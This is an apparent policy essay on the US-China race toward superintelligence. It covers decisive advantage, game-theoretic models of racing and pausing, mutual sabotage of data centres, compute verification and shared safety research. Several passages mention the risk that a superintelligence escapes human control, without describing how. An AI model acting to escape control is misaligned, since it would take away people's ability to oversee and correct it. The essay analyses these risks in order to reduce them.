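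The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, also wanted a race. The first of the 32 recommendations in its November 2024 report was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to MeriTalk. The commission expected AGI to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which sounds more like superintelligence. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) found a broad appetite in both parties in Washington for outcompeting China.

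The urgency of both proposals comes from the idea of a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower all rivals. If superintelligence only made a country richer and its army somewhat better, coming second would be bearable. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes how a decisive advantage is supposed to arise. AI takes over AI research, so a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to invent weapons and defences that rivals can't counter, and stops their AI programmes by threat or force. This requires the AI to obey the leader at every step.

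### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the idea of a decisive advantage for the sake of argument and conclude that it makes racing a mistake. They point out that the advantage requires a sudden jump in military power, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one. It also requires a way to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities has not been overpowered.

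A rival that believes all this has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the war stays small. Better security would stop the rival from stealing the leader's research and erasing the lead, but it would also leave attack as the rival's only way to avoid defeat.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and there would be less reason to race against it. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the data centres and electricity it would need. Or the rival might think it could win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

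Their second danger is loss of control, which would be worst with a system that could defeat every army. The sudden jump in ability that a decisive advantage requires would also leave little time to develop new safety methods, and existing ones might not work on a much stronger system.

The third danger is to the winner's own institutions. Whoever commanded a superintelligence that could overpower China could also overpower Congress. A race makes this worse because the government would develop the system quickly and in secret, leaving the public little chance to decide who should command it.

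Rendall and colleagues also describe three risks, but their first is that the United States could lose the race. At most one country can win, so a government in a comfortable position that starts an avoidable race may finish second. Their other two risks are war and loss of control. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an apparently harmless computing project. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it saw its rival's AI improving explosively. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States could end up fighting anyway.

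Katzke and Futerman admit that a government could understand the danger and still race. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. This reasoning is sound only if the 20% doesn't depend on what the United States does. If China is building mainly because it fears an American project, holding back might reduce the figure to 5%, which would make it safer than racing.

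### Doubts about decisive advantage

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could end nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he writes that an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time, using a plan that nobody could test beforehand. If the defender has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, at least one weapon survives 87% of the time. Even if the chance is 99.9%, at least one survives 18% of the time.

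The defender can also make the attacker's job harder. It can add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or move submarines into large lakes where enemy ships can't follow. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can predict the choice without seeing the coin. Wealth makes little difference to whether a country can deter an attack. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons still protect it from invasion.

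Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to nuclear weapons may be like gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. They may be right, but that doesn't help the case for racing because, as Fearon points out, if superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, no safeguard would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

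Other critics think a decisive advantage might exist but wouldn't last, because spies would copy the technology. Soviet spies got important information from the original Manhattan Project. Stealing a model can close a gap in days, although the thief still needs enough computers to run it.

If these doubts are right and a country can survive coming second, it has much less reason to race, and its rival has much less reason to bomb its data centres. The doubts do less to reduce the other two dangers. The nuclear weapons that protect China from the United States don't protect Americans from whoever commands an American superintelligence. An AI system could also escape human control and do enormous damage even if it couldn't defeat a nuclear power. Fearon says he has no considered view on threats from AI systems acting for themselves.

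A government may still race, or strike early in a crisis, if it hasn't heard of Fearon's argument or doesn't believe it.

### When holding back pays

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two equal countries would hold back. Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or speeds up by neglecting safety. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. If only one country speeds up, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either country speeds up, both lose c because of the added danger.

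Suppose the rival keeps to the normal pace. Doing the same gives a country an even chance of coming first, worth 0.5A + 0.5B. Speeding up is worth (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that speeding up pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16. The table shows what one country can expect when the danger costs less than that and when it costs more:

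| What the countries do | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| This country speeds up alone | 66 | 46 |
| The rival speeds up alone | 34 | 14 |
| Both speed up | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one among trading firms, and both countries end up with 50 instead of 60. When c is 30, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence better than the usual prisoner's dilemma does. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also rejects the usual description.

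The more dangerous a country thinks the race is, the less it needs to trust its rival before holding back. With the numbers above, it should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is more than 16/c. That threshold is 53% when c is 30, but only 10% when c is 160. It is about 11% with the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use as an illustration.

However, in the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country whose rival has already sped up should always do the same, however large c is. The model assumes that one reckless country creates the whole danger, so a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the answer could change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one. They also study a version in which countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to maintain while AGI seems far away, because a country that cheats puts more years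 of benefits at risk, so an agreement may be easier to make early. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* shows how to calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a moratorium to make sense. A safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If W is 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. "Pausing" here means developing slowly enough to be completely safe, so a country that pauses can still win, with no risk of causing a catastrophe.

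Take two equal countries with W at 1 and little luck in the race. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. A country that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, and each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average. Pausing is therefore better when

0.5 > 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which means that C must be more than about 1.6.

So each country prefers a shared moratorium if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad, compared with losing, as winning would be good. If the rival races, C has to be about 8.9 before pausing is better. The same formulas give different answers when one country has a lead big enough to win 88% of the time if both follow the same policy:

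| Value of C needed to make pausing better | Equal countries | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | 1.6 | Any value | 3.6 |
| If the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

If both countries put C at 2, the leader pauses and the follower races. A long American lead would therefore make it easier for the United States to be careful, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but it would also give China more reason to take risks.

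The thresholds in the bottom row depend on the unusual meaning of "pausing". A country that truly stopped while its rival continued could never win but would still face the rival's 15% chance of catastrophe, so it would do better to race at any value of C. A real ban would therefore have to be mutual, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues.

Making defeat less terrible also helps. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for a shared moratorium between equal countries falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Better-protected nuclear forces could lower W by convincing a government that it would survive coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States become more resilient to AI-enabled attacks, whoever gets to AGI first, instead of trying to win the race or restrict it.

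Nobody knows what value of C governments have in mind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites signs that C is rising, such as the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023 and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Much of this evidence predates the Trump administration, which revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on its first day in office.

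### Whether China is racing

All these calculations assume that the rival wants to race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, studied the claim that China is racing toward superintelligence to dominate the world and concluded that it was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the claim, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government thinks regulation helps China.

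There is some evidence for this claim, whatever its origin. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment, and DeepSeek's founder says his aim is AGI. But these are statements by companies, and American companies say the same things while spending more.

The evidence against a race seems stronger. A government that expected a decisive advantage would presumably keep its best models secret, but Chinese companies have published theirs for anyone to download. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. Beijing's published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A secret Chinese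 programme is possible, but it would need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide.

The missile gap of the 1950s shows what can happen when a country races against an imagined leader. American intelligence officials thought in 1958 that the Soviet Union might have 500 long-range missiles within about four years. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. Satellite photographs had largely disproved it by late 1961, but the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said in 1967 that with better information the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. The Soviet Union had fallen far behind by 1962, when it put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up the difference, and the two countries came close to nuclear war.

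Today's version differs because the fear is about what China might do next, which satellites can't photograph. Few Americans think China already has the best AI, and anyone can test the Chinese models that are public. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes the race Aschenbrenner predicts more likely. Chinese officials can read his essay, the commission's report and Hegseth's memorandum.

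### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that any country rushing to build superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A rival would first spy on the project. It could then disrupt training with cyberattacks and, if these failed, attack the data centres. If every government expected this, none would start, even if they did not trust one another. The paper calls this deterrent mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

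*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a 2025 reply by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, describes two difficulties. The first is detecting a dash for superintelligence in time. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but an intelligence explosion could begin inside data centres that also serve ordinary customers. The second is doing enough damage. If each cyberattack delays a project by two months, rivals need six successful attacks a year to stop it. Destroying the data centres would cause a longer delay, but the researchers would still know how to build the model, and copies of it might exist elsewhere.

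The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. China might hesitate to bomb a data centre in Texas, because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. It would take that risk only if it expected something at least as bad from an American superintelligence. Deterrence therefore depends on the same belief in a decisive advantage that makes countries want to race. A government that agreed with Fearon would have little reason to carry out the threat, though it would also have less to fear if the project went ahead.

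A mistake could make this way of slowing the race more dangerous than having none. A government might mistake an ordinary new model for the start of a rush to superintelligence and attack, or mistake an accidental fire at a data centre for sabotage and retaliate. Hotlines and agreed warning signs would reduce this risk, but governments would need to set them up before a crisis.

### Verified limits on compute

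Two countries that wanted to hold back could agree to limit the compute used for the most advanced AI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in another chapter of the Perry World House book that compute is the natural thing to count. A few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and large data centres use a lot of electricity and are easy to see. Inspectors could track chips from the factory to where they end up, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

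Imperfect inspections could still deter cheating. In the earlier example with c at 10, an honest country gets 60 and a cheat who is never caught gets 66. If the rival notices in time and speeds up too, the cheat gets only 50. Cheating leaves a country worse off on average once inspectors catch more than 38% of cheats early enough for the rival to respond.

It is harder to tell what the chips are being used for. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. Brundage doubts that outside observation alone could distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones, and he is probably right, since frontier developers serve customers and train new models on the same chips. Inspectors would probably need access to the software, or chips that could prove what they had been used for without revealing anything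 else. Governments have often preferred an arms race to letting a rival inspect their secrets so closely.

Better algorithms could defeat the limits even if every inspection worked. Biden's 2023 order made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. If training an equally good model took only a third as much compute each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years and be much easier to hide. Katzke and Futerman accept that such improvements, or training spread over many small sites, would make an agreement harder to enforce. A cap on a country's total compute would stay effective longer than a cap on single training runs, because it would also limit the experiments that produce better algorithms. But it would also limit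 ordinary business use of AI, so governments would find it much harder to accept.

### Shared safety research

Sharing safety research is the least demanding step for governments. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a country that learns how to prevent this has a reason to tell everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a precedent from the Cold War, when each side was safer if the other's nuclear weapons were protected against unauthorised use. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that provide this protection.

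The work could start without a treaty, and one country could start it alone by publishing what it knows. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. Brundage suggests joint research projects, visits between laboratories and advance notice of major new models. These contacts might also build some of the trust that limits on compute would need.

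Safety research is harder to share than a design for a lock, because some of it also makes AI more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, partly to make AI do what people want. Amadori and colleagues credit the method with making ChatGPT possible. A government that thinks it is in a race may therefore classify its best safety work. Better safety methods could also encourage countries to deploy systems they would otherwise have considered too dangerous, as Stafford and colleagues found in their model.

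Sharing would also fail if nobody had a solution to share, or if the leading country thought it had no time to use one. A permissive action link did not make a missile slower, but checking a superintelligence could delay its use. If a proper check takes six months, a country with a two-month lead may skip it even if it knows how to do it.
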